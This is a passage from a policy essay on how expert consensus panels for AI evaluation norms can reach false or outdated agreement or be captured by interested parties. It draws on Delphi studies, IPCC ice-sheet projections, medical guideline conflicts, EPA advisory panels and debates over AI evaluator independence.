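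| Type of surgery | Items on which patients and professionals agreed, after seeing only their own group's ratings | After seeing both groups' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 65% | 78% |

The type of feedback made little difference to how often people changed their ratings. But it changed which items patients or professionals kept, affecting 3 to 22% of the items depending on the project and the group.

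In the colorectal project, patients first gave "passing blood" an average rating of 7, while professionals gave it 5. Among patients who then saw only other patients' ratings, 79% rated it as essential. Among those who also saw the professionals' ratings, only 55% did, below the threshold. The patients may have realised that the symptom mattered less than they had thought, or they may have deferred to the professionals about something the patients knew better from experience. Conformity can't explain every difference. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' ratings were less likely to call it essential than those who did not.

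Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone each group's ratings separately, because this may improve agreement. But more agreement does not mean that the final list is better. Schifano and Niederberger also describe a similar randomised study by MacLennan and colleagues that did not confirm the effect, so it may not be general.

### Dropout, rewording and closed items

Agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 12 of 20 panellists (60%) support an item, and four opponents then leave. In the next round, 12 of the remaining 16 (75%) support it, so the item passes a 70% threshold.

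In the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, panels that did not grow were on average 19% smaller in the last round than in the first. If everyone who left such a panel had opposed an item, the item would pass a 70% threshold if it started with at least 57% support. Usually some supporters leave too, which makes the effect smaller. But Brookes and colleagues note that earlier research suggests people with minority opinions are more likely to drop out. Some panels also shrink far more, and OBrien mentions a Delphi that lost about 80% of its panel.

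Organisers often invite only those who answered the previous round, so anyone who misses one questionnaire is excluded from all later rounds. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, 61% responded when organisers invited everyone to every round, compared with 46% when they invited only previous respondents. Organisers can also show how much the result depends on the missing people. In the example, support is 60% if the four who left still oppose the item and 80% if they all now support it. Readers can't tell from the panel's final 75% which figure is closer to the truth.

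Another way to get agreement is to reword an item until nobody objects. A panel might split over "Uplift studies must include a comparison group with internet access but no AI." The steering group changes it to "Uplift studies should consider an appropriate comparison group where feasible", and 95% approve. Supporters think they have won, even though the new wording lets opponents ignore the requirement. Nasa and colleagues warn that the steering group's own views can influence how it rewrites items, even unintentionally. Sometimes rewording does clear up a real misunderstanding. To check whether it has, organisers could ask panellists to name a study that would break the new rule. If they can't think of one, or name quite different studies, they have agreed only on the wording.

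The organisers of a survey on American drug policy were more careful about this. They reduced the panel's 78 proposed objectives to 55 but left some similar ones separate because they did not want to misinterpret what people had proposed, as Irene Jillson explains in *The National Drug-Abuse Policy Delphi* (1975).

Closing an item once it passes also favours agreement. Suppose each of 30 panellists has a 65% chance of supporting an item whenever they rate it. The item has about a 36% chance of passing a 70% threshold in one round. If it stays open until it passes, its chance of passing within three rounds is about 73%, assuming that panellists answer independently each time. Real panellists are more consistent, so the true effect is smaller, but it still favours agreement because only items that fail are rated again. Closing items keeps questionnaires short, which may reduce dropout, but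 Schifano and Niederberger point out that organisers then can't check whether the agreement would have lasted.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

A group can agree on a figure by leaving out what it can't agree on, as happened in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, asks scientists to assess published research and write a joint report. Its 2001 report said it was widely agreed that a major loss of ice from West Antarctica was very unlikely in the 21st century. The following year, Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and glaciers behind it began flowing several times faster. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this.

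In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. This range assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the rate of 1993 to 2003. The IPCC added that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the flow increased in line with temperature. It said larger rises were possible, but that it understood ice flow too poorly to estimate their likelihood or give an upper bound.

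These caveats were honest, but a range is easier to quote than an explanation of what it leaves out. The top of the 2001 range had been 88 centimetres. A reader who compared only the two ranges could have concluded that the danger had shrunk, when scientists had become less sure about the ice.

Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that policymakers needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out or play down. They wanted the IPCC to pay more attention to disagreement and to uncertainty about the models. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, used interviews and documents to trace how the 2001 agreement broke down. New observations were part of the reason the IPCC could not produce a new projection for West Antarctica, but O'Reilly and colleagues also blamed how it had chosen authors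 and how those authors worked together in their writing groups.

Agreement came too early in 2001, when the authors were confident in models that lacked an important process. In 2007 they responded to the new evidence, but their main range covered only the part of the problem they could model.

Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment*, asked 22 experts about the part that had been so hard to model. They combined the answers with Cooke's classical model. These are the estimates for 2100:

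| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets alone | Rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers gave a median total of 111 centimetres for 5°C, with a 90% range from 62 to 238. The top of this range is 127 centimetres above the median and the bottom is 49 below it. The 2007 range did not show this long upper tail, which matters most to someone deciding how high to build a flood barrier.

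The comparison with 2007 is inexact because the experts had twelve more years of evidence and considered different scenarios. Nobody can yet check their estimates for 2100. Oppenheimer and Cooke, who had an interest in showing the value of elicitation, also helped to run the study as Bamber's co-authors. Still, the study shows that experts can put numbers on a danger before they agree on how to model it.

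An AI panel could make the same omission the IPCC made in 2007. If its members agree on how to score a biology benchmark but not on how to estimate what a determined group could do with the model, they may publish guidance on the benchmark alone. Developers could then report a precise score, and readers might mistake it for a measure of the whole risk. Printing an elicited probability for the disputed part beside the score would make that mistake less likely.

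### Which AI practices could become outdated

Ice sheets change slowly compared with AI models. A panel that takes a year to agree may be endorsing a method that evaluators have already begun to abandon, and a published norm gives them a reason to keep using it. These examples, some of them hypothetical, show which practices are most at risk:

| Agreed practice | What could make it outdated | Wording that would last longer |
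|---|---|---|
| Give the comparison group internet access but no AI | Search engines put AI answers at the top of the page | Give the group the tools people would otherwise use, and list them |
| Report the temperature setting | Developers stop letting users set it | Report every setting needed to repeat the test |
| Use one named biology benchmark | The best models all score near the maximum | Use a test that still separates current models, and show that it does |
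| Adjust prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions | Evaluators replace many short questions with a few long tasks for AI agents | Keep the final test separate from anything used to adjust the prompts |

The wording in the last column will last longer because it states a purpose instead of a technique. But it is vaguer, so people can endorse it while meaning different things, as in the rewording example. A panel could avoid this by agreeing on the purpose and publishing a specific, dated example of how to achieve it. When search engines change, the organisers would replace the example and keep the purpose.

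Organisers have good reason to agree early on a minimum, especially for reporting. Nearly all the published results in the *Evaluation Cards* audit lacked basic settings. If nobody records which version of a model an evaluator tested, later researchers may be unable to find out. An unnecessary line in a report takes little effort to write, and organisers can delete the requirement later. A mistaken rule about technique, however, could waste an eight-week laboratory trial, and a mistaken threshold could let a dangerous model through.

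The main drawback of a minimum is that evaluators may treat it as all they need to do. The panel should therefore state which important questions it left open, so that nobody assumes an evaluation is complete because it meets the minimum.

### How well the remedies work

Organisers can reduce the majority's influence by sending panellists the group's reasons but not its ratings. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, randomly assigned experts to see either reasons alone or reasons with statistics. According to Brookes and colleagues, both groups changed their opinions by similar amounts, but those who saw only reasons agreed less. This suggests that the statistics produced the extra agreement.

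It may also help to remind people of their own earlier answers. Meijering and Tobi tested this in another randomised trial, reported in *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018). According to Schifano and Niederberger, experts who saw their earlier ratings changed them less often, though the trial found no effect on the final level of consensus.

A panel can become more accurate when its members change more of their answers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions. When the feedback included a relevant fact as well as the median and quartiles, people changed more answers and became significantly more accurate. An AI panel's organisers could therefore send out new trial results and written reasons after the first round and withhold the percentages until the final vote. They would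 still have to choose which reasons to include, so letting dissenters write their own would be sensible.

Stability checks deal with a different problem, in which organisers keep adding rounds until enough people give in. Scheibe and colleagues compared how many people chose each rating in successive rounds. For one goal, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12. Each person who changes their rating lowers one count and raises another, so they halved this total to get a net change of six people out of 21, or 28.6%. Between the next two rounds the change was 9.5%. They treated anything under 15% as stable, because about that much movement occurred even among people who had already chosen the most popular rating. By the third round, eight of the nine goals were stable.

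With this rule, a panel can stop while it is still split into two camps. But the check can't detect every kind of false agreement. In the dropout example, none of the remaining 16 people changed their rating, so their answers were stable even though support appeared to rise from 60% to 75%. A panel that has converged on false feedback can also be stable. Only 9% of the health Delphis that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed used stability to decide when to stop.

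Dissent reports preserve information that a pass mark alone leaves out. Nasa and colleagues argue that organisers should report and interpret lasting disagreement as carefully as consensus. Jillson's drug-policy survey did something similar when it listed 21 of its 55 objectives as having no clear verdict on feasibility, because the ratings were polarised or widely spread.

A good dissent report would also describe what evidence could prove the minority right. Suppose four panellists oppose an internet-only comparison group because they expect most of its members to get AI answers from search engines. The organisers could publish that prediction, and the next trial could record how many members did. The dissenters could then change the norm without first persuading the whole panel.

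Some panels use a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method meant to map differences of opinion. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used one to study European AI policy. Of the 203 experts invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. The second-round panel saw only general findings from the first, so nobody could follow a detailed majority score. But only 12 people answered both rounds, and the second round asked mostly new questions, so the study provides little evidence about how individuals change their minds. The experts broadly agreed that keeping AI regulation up to date would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical details.

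Ojanen and colleagues also mention sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. An AI evaluation norm could have a similar expiry date, but a busy panel might renew the old text without much thought. To prevent this, organisers could show panellists the latest evidence and ask for new private ratings before reminding them how the last panel voted. They could also hold an early review if something important changes, such as all the leading models reaching the top score on a recommended benchmark.

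Frequent reviews would take a lot of time in such a small field, and tired panellists are more likely to drop out. It would make sense to put short expiry dates on rules about particular techniques and action thresholds, which can do the most harm when outdated. A requirement to record the model version can safely stay in force until someone gives a reason to change it.

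## Capture by interested parties

Capture means steering a norm toward the interests of those it is meant to constrain, or of others with a stake in it. In AI evaluation, the first group is mainly the developers. The second includes companies that sell tests, donors with a cause, and governments that want their own industry to win. An expiry date does not prevent capture, which can happen when a panel first writes the norm and each time a panel renews it.

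Interested parties also have a legitimate role. If a developer warns a panel that a proposal to publish test questions would let its rivals train on the answers, that is useful information, and other members can check the claim and outvote the developer. If the developer threatens to stop funding the panel unless it drops the proposal, the threat has no bearing on whether the proposal is sound. One way to distinguish legitimate influence from capture is to ask whether the panel would have written the same norm if it had heard the same information from somebody with no money, votes or access to offer. Nobody can run that comparison, so people usually have to infer capture from how the panel worked.

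A conflict of interest is a warning sign of capture but doesn't prove it. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* quotes the US Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of a secondary interest unduly influencing someone's judgment. Many people with a conflict judge honestly. A captured norm can even be correct, if the test a company favours happens to be the best one, but a captured panel would be less likely to notice if another test were better.

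Interested parties can influence a norm at several points:

| Point of entry | Example for a panel on uplift studies |
|---|---|
| Funding | A developer pays for the panel and could decline to pay for the next one |
| Agenda | The questionnaire covers how to report a laboratory trial, but not when a developer must run one |
| Choice of panellists | Companies nominate experts whose views they already know |
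| Access to evidence | A developer shares the internal tests that went well |
| Final wording | An editor adds "where appropriate" after the last vote |
| Adoption | Companies offer to follow the norm only if governments accept it in place of a law |

Drug companies know the value of the third of these. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook that advises companies to identify influential doctors who can, among other things, help draft treatment guidelines. The wording in the fifth row has a real counterpart in the Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments, which describes how member firms carry them out "where appropriate", a phrase that can leave the decision to the company.

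### Drug companies and medical guidelines

Most research on capture concerns doctors who write guidelines while receiving money from companies that sell the treatments. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined how expert panels had recently redefined 14 common conditions in the United States. A wider definition turns more people into patients, which usually means more customers for drugs. Of the 16 publications studied, ten widened the definition, one narrowed it, and five had an unclear effect. None included a rigorous assessment of the harm the change might do.

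Fourteen panels had published disclosures. On average, 75% of their members had ties to drug, device or similar companies, and those members typically had ties to seven companies each. One panel created the category of "pre-hypertension" for people whose blood pressure is raised but not high enough for the usual diagnosis. Nine of its 11 members had industry ties, and three companies that sold blood pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11.

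These figures show that ties are common, but not that they caused the changes. The panels gave medical reasons, such as new evidence that people just below an old cutoff were at risk. The data also show little sign that panels with more ties were more likely to widen definitions. Among the panels with individual figures, an average of 72% of members had ties on those that widened a definition, compared with 73% on the others. (One panel made two decisions and counts in both groups.) This comparison is weak because it covers few panels and only one had no ties.

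In a 2020 systematic review, Nejstgaard and colleagues examined more directly whether guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were more likely to recommend the product concerned. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports the result as a relative risk of 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69. So if 40% of guidelines without conflicts favoured a product, about 50% of those with conflicts would, though the true figure could plausibly be from 37% to 68%. If conflicts made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

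The review also covered advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Pooling all four kinds of document gave the same ratio with a narrower interval, 1.09 to 1.44, so the association is probably real. Companies may create it by influencing experts or by hiring those who already like their products. Both possibilities are reasons for caution when choosing a panel.

Researchers have paid much less attention to influence in the opposite direction. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, found 12 studies of such conflicts. All of them covered ties to drug companies, but only one looked at insurers, which save money when a guideline recommends less treatment. A panel on AI evaluation could make the same omission if it asked members about their ties to developers but not to companies that sell tests.

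### The Surviving Sepsis Campaign

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2001 the PROWESS trial reported that Eli Lilly's new drug, recombinant activated protein C, reduced deaths within 28 days by 6.1 percentage points. But the trial's protocol changed partway through, and the drug seemed to cause serious bleeding. *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, an article on the drug's use in the UK, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's outside advisers split 10 to 10. The agency approved the drug, but only for patients at high risk of death.

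Sales of Lilly's sepsis drug fell far short of predictions. According to Eichacker and Natanson's *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures* (2008), Lilly then hired a public relations firm, and the resulting marketing programme included a campaign to raise awareness of sepsis and build momentum for treatment guidelines. Medical societies launched the Surviving Sepsis Campaign in 2002, and its experts published guidelines in 2004 that gave Lilly's drug one of the highest ratings. Lilly had provided more than 90% of the funding up to that point, and many of the participants had relationships with the company. The campaign later included the drug in a "bundle" of treatments meant for measuring hospitals' performance, and sought to work with a body that accredits hospitals.

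Eichacker and Natanson, of the US National Institutes of Health, had first set out this history with Robert Danner in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. They accepted that many contributors sincerely wanted to save lives, but thought commercial interests had overtaken the process.

The campaign's defence was that Lilly had paid without taking part. According to the 2004 guidelines, no company representatives attended the meetings, and companies could not comment on the recommendations. If so, Lilly did not control the wording, but its money could still have affected which guidelines got written and who wrote them. Experts with no ties to Lilly might also have given the same high rating, because the grade depended on the type of evidence, which here included a large randomised trial, and not on the controversy about it.

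Later trials made it possible to check the recommendation. Wiedermann and Kaneider (2005), in *A meta-analysis of controlled trials of recombinant human activated protein C therapy*, combined PROWESS with a second trial, for a total of 4,329 patients. Patients who received the drug were 0.92 times as likely to die as those who did not, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.02, so the benefit was no longer clear. *The Emperor Has No Clothes?*, a review of sepsis research, adds that researchers stopped a trial in children early because it was unlikely to succeed. In the final trial, 26.4% of patients on the drug died, compared with 24.2% on a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Lilly withdrew the drug in 2011.

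The campaign's endorsement was therefore probably a mistake, but regulators in the US and Europe had made a similar one on the same evidence. *Surviving sepsis*, a commentary on the guidelines, notes that the 2008 update had no corporate sponsor. That update gave the drug only a weak recommendation. By then the campaign also had new trial results and a new grading system, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from removing corporate sponsorship.

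### The US panels on fine particles

Governments can also steer a panel by choosing who sits on it. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, has to review its limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can get deep into the lungs. A committee of seven scientists advises the agency, normally with help from a larger panel of specialists. In 2012 the agency set the annual average limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

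| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | The EPA bars scientists who hold its research grants from its advisory committees |
| October 2018 | The EPA disbands the specialist panel on particles |
| October 2019 | Twenty members of the disbanded panel meet independently and recommend a limit of 8 to 10 |
| December 2019 | Most members of the official committee recommend keeping the limit at 12 |
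| December 2020 | The EPA keeps the limit at 12 |
| March 2021 | A new administration dismisses the committee and later appoints another |
| March 2022 | The new committee agrees unanimously that 12 is too high; most members want 8 to 10, and the rest 10 to 11 |
| February 2024 | The EPA lowers the limit to 9 |
| November 2025 | The EPA, under another administration, asks a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit |

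Each side accused the other of packing the committee. Critics of the 2019 committee pointed out that its chair, Tony Cox, had done consulting work for industry. They also said the ban on grant holders, which a federal court struck down in 2020, had excluded leading academics but not people with industry funding. Critics of the new committee sued unsuccessfully, arguing that many of its members had received EPA grants and that none came from industry.

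The reversal alone can't show which committee was biased, because some new studies had appeared by 2022 and the members disagreed about method. Cox wanted stronger proof of causation than most researchers in the field, who would draw conclusions from many observational studies taken together. The law also requires a limit with "an adequate margin of safety", and deciding what is adequate is partly a value judgment. The 2022 advice wasn't fully independent confirmation of the 2019 report, because the new chair, Lianne Sheppard, had served on the disbanded panel.

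But one side's evidence was stronger. In April 2019 the official committee told the EPA that it needed more expertise, and asked the agency to bring back the specialist panel or appoint a similar one. The agency named a pool of consultants instead. Its career staff also concluded, while the first administration was still in office, that the evidence could call the limit of 12 into question. I think these facts make the 2019 advice the less reliable of the two, whatever the motives behind it.

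Both administrations removed experts before asking for the advice they used, and outsiders could see this without understanding any epidemiology. A government institute that sets AI norms could guard against the same suspicion by giving panellists fixed terms that span elections and publishing its reasons whenever it dismisses someone early.

### EU standards and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a company complies with certain requirements if it follows the official European standards for them. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two standards bodies, writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

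In the committee's defence, its members come through national standards bodies, which cast the formal votes, and EU law requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage consumer groups, trade unions and small firms to take part. Companies also know what is technically feasible. But a large company can pay someone to attend meetings for years, while a consumer group often can't, so even an open process can end up with mostly corporate members. To find out whether the companies weakened any standard, one would have to compare drafts and see whose objections changed them, because a count of members does not show this.

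Evaluations that companies create themselves go through even less of a process. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments describe benchmarks in the language of standards, which suggests that experts have deliberated and agreed. In their view, this shifts authority from specialists in consumer protection, civil rights and privacy to AI experts, including those at the companies that sell the systems. If policymakers adopt a company's own test, the company has captured the norm without needing to influence a panel.

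The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, drew complaints from both campaign groups and industry. Independent chairs drafted it with input from nearly 1,000 participants, but AI developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that this gave developers privileged access. The European Commission had explained that developers were the Code's main addressees. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

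Meta's refusal is some evidence that companies did not get everything they wanted, but a company can object to a rule it has already helped to soften. A change between drafts is more informative. The drafters moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks developers had to assess to a list they only had to consider, and civil society groups protested. The drafters could reasonably have thought that other laws dealt with discrimination better, so the change alone doesn't establish capture. A published record of who had asked for the change, and why, would have made it easier to judge whether companies had captured the process.

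The Code also expects developers of the riskiest models to use independent external evaluators, unless they search and can't find a qualified one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop in July 2026 on who should count as qualified and independent, at which the Commission's AI Office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The office had selected organisations for their experience of evaluating models and their thought leadership in AI governance, so many of those present could expect the office to score them later.

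Interested parties suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and managerial independence, and raised some concerns. The office replied in a written report and kept control of the final decision, which is a reasonable way to get advice from people with a stake. Hearing from consumer groups would still help, but they might struggle to meet selection criteria based on evaluation experience.

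If the office simply added the two scores, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 2 for independence would beat one with 5 for each. A minimum for each score would prevent this. But if the minimum for independence were so high that almost nobody met it, developers could use the exception and have no external evaluator.

### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators have also written independence rules for themselves. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which had twelve member organisations by late 2026. SecureBio, a member that helped develop AEF-1, lists the standard's main requirements in its own principles for model assessment. Evaluators must have enough access to the model, control their own analysis, and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer may control the evaluator's work or make payment depend on the results. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for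 some assessments and discloses this. Developers see its reports before publication and can have confidential information removed, but not unfavourable findings.

In November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questioned whether the Forum's members were independent at all. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asked how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. Panels closer to government have also faced such complaints. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

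People involved in the Forum's work responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. He then went through the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and listed what he saw as loopholes:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
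- The standard prohibits control by the developer under test, but not by a rival. A rival's shares in the evaluator only have to be disclosed.
- Its questions about financial interests cover spouses and dependents, but would miss a brother or sister.
- It can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models after a harsh report.
- It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

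Some of these gaps have already mattered. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". METR had disclosed this itself, which is how Bak-Coleman found it. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess it from inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, though Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

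AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator would take to include a job offer. But people filling in a checklist can easily forget something that isn't on it. The Forum could fix the employment omission by asking about employment over the past four years and any current negotiations. The last two items on the list are harder to fix, because they concern pressures that may never appear in a contract.

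Some members disclose more than a yes or no on a checklist. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. But the percentages cover only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would leave out a gift from a former employee who still owned shares.

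Knowing where funding comes from also doesn't show how it influences evaluation norms. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may want tougher tests than developers do, even if those donors own shares in AI companies. Their influence may be greater on the choice of what to test, leading to many tests for catastrophic risks and few for everyday harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. A good way to test for bias would be to have evaluators with different funders assess the same model independently, then compare their conclusions.

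### Knowledge and dependence

The people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that build them, or rely on those companies for access, funding or their next job. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, but that outsiders may lack the information and skills that evaluations require.

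*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials answered that the research community has always been small and that lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. But one of the lead outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI is married to someone who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the spouse joined the board after the investigation had ended.

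Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. He also argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

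Control over evidence may be an even bigger problem than friendship. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's conclusion instead of checking it.

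An evaluator from outside the safety community can have commercial ties to the developer in place of social ones. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to test its models from inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An open letter published the same day, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), said that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

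A panel therefore has to decide how much bias to accept in return for knowledge. Suppose company insiders underestimate a risk by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while outsiders have no bias but a standard deviation of 20 points. The typical error (the square root of bias² + standard deviation²) is about 11 points for one insider and 20 for one outsider. For the average of nine people with independent random errors, it is about 10 points for insiders and 7 for outsiders, because averaging reduces random errors but not a shared bias.

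But if the outsiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically off by 15 points, and the insiders are again more accurate. Giving the outsiders access to the insiders' evidence would help much more than adding people, provided the insiders don't choose which evidence to share.

### Disclosure, recusal, witnesses and separate funding

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but people often don't disclose their conflicts of interest. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 53% of the 254 authors had conflicts, but only one guideline included a conflict statement. Disclosures can also be incomplete. In *Correction*, Vincent (2006), a member of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's steering committee, added to the disclosure for an article on sepsis care. He listed grants or fees from 14 companies, including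 Lilly.

Even full disclosure leaves readers to guess how much the ties mattered, and it may backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

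Disclosure is more useful when it covers the whole process, not only the people involved. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports on AI evaluations state who the auditors were, what they examined, how they did it, what access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. A consensus panel could publish the same information about itself, along with who funded it and who edited the final text. Readers learn much less from a one-line notice, such as the statement by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, that Google supported its proposals on outside access to frontier models and that the views are not necessarily Google's.

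Recusal goes further by keeping people with a conflict from voting on the items it affects. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended that only a minority of a guideline panel should have conflicts and that the chair should have none. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 41 organisations that required most committee members to be free of conflicts. Twenty-five of them had still produced a guideline on which most members disclosed financial ties to industry.

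Recusal can also decide the result. Suppose eight members of a 20-person panel work for AI companies. Two of them support mandatory external testing, as do ten of the other 12 members. If everyone votes, support is 60% and the item fails a 75% threshold, but if the company staff recuse themselves, support is 83% and it passes. Organisers should therefore publish both figures, along with the objectors' reasons.

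Inviting company staff as non-voting witnesses keeps their knowledge available. Bak-Coleman explains that the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology do something similar, letting a panellist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Their rules also count ties to the maker of a competing product. But a persuasive witness can still influence the panel's votes, and can leave out inconvenient results. An AI panel could reduce this risk by taking evidence in writing, asking for the underlying data, and holding its final discussion after the witnesses have left. Of the remedies a panel can adopt on its own, using non-voting witnesses seems to me the best suited to AI evaluation, because excluding company staff altogether would lose too much information.

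Separate funding addresses a pressure that the other remedies leave in place. When Anthropic announced the Accenture arrangement, it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. For medical guidelines, Eichacker and Natanson had suggested a central fund that companies would pay into without deciding how the money was spent. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* models its proposal on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

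A pooled fund would stop any one developer from punishing an evaluator for a harsh report by cutting its funding. But all developers might prefer cheaper and easier tests, and if contributions were voluntary, they could threaten to leave together. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but the government would then probably choose who ran the fund, and a new administration could replace those people, as the EPA's leaders replaced their advisers. Evaluators would also still need access to models, and unless the law required developers to provide it, a developer could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

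## When agreed guidance tracks validity

Even a panel that nobody has captured can agree on a norm that makes evaluations worse. People who cite a panel's agreement as evidence for a norm are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Each panellist is more likely to be right than wrong about the norm.
2. The panellists' errors are at least partly independent, so they don't all make the same mistake.
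3. The question has a right answer.
4. The procedure carries what the panellists know into the final result.

### Are panellists better than chance?

The mathematics behind this argument comes from a theorem about group decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions: a yes-or-no question, a majority vote, and independent judges who all have the same chance of being right. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% if each judge's chance is above 50%, and falls if it is below 50%.

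| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Experts usually do better than chance, but they can do worse on a question where the available evidence is misleading. An example is the hypothetical biosecurity panel of spring 2025, whose members had all seen impressive benchmark scores. Adding ninety more experts who had seen the same scores would have made the wrong verdict more likely. Seed questions can show whether a panel does better than chance, provided those questions are similar enough to the real one.

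Adding members can also make a panel less accurate when the new members know less. Suppose three specialists are each right 80% of the time, so their majority is right about 90% of the time. If the organisers add eight people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority of all eleven is right only about 80% of the time, even though every newcomer is better than chance. An institute may still have good reasons to include the eight, such as fairness or doubts about who the real specialists are. But it should not expect a panel to be more accurate just because it is bigger.

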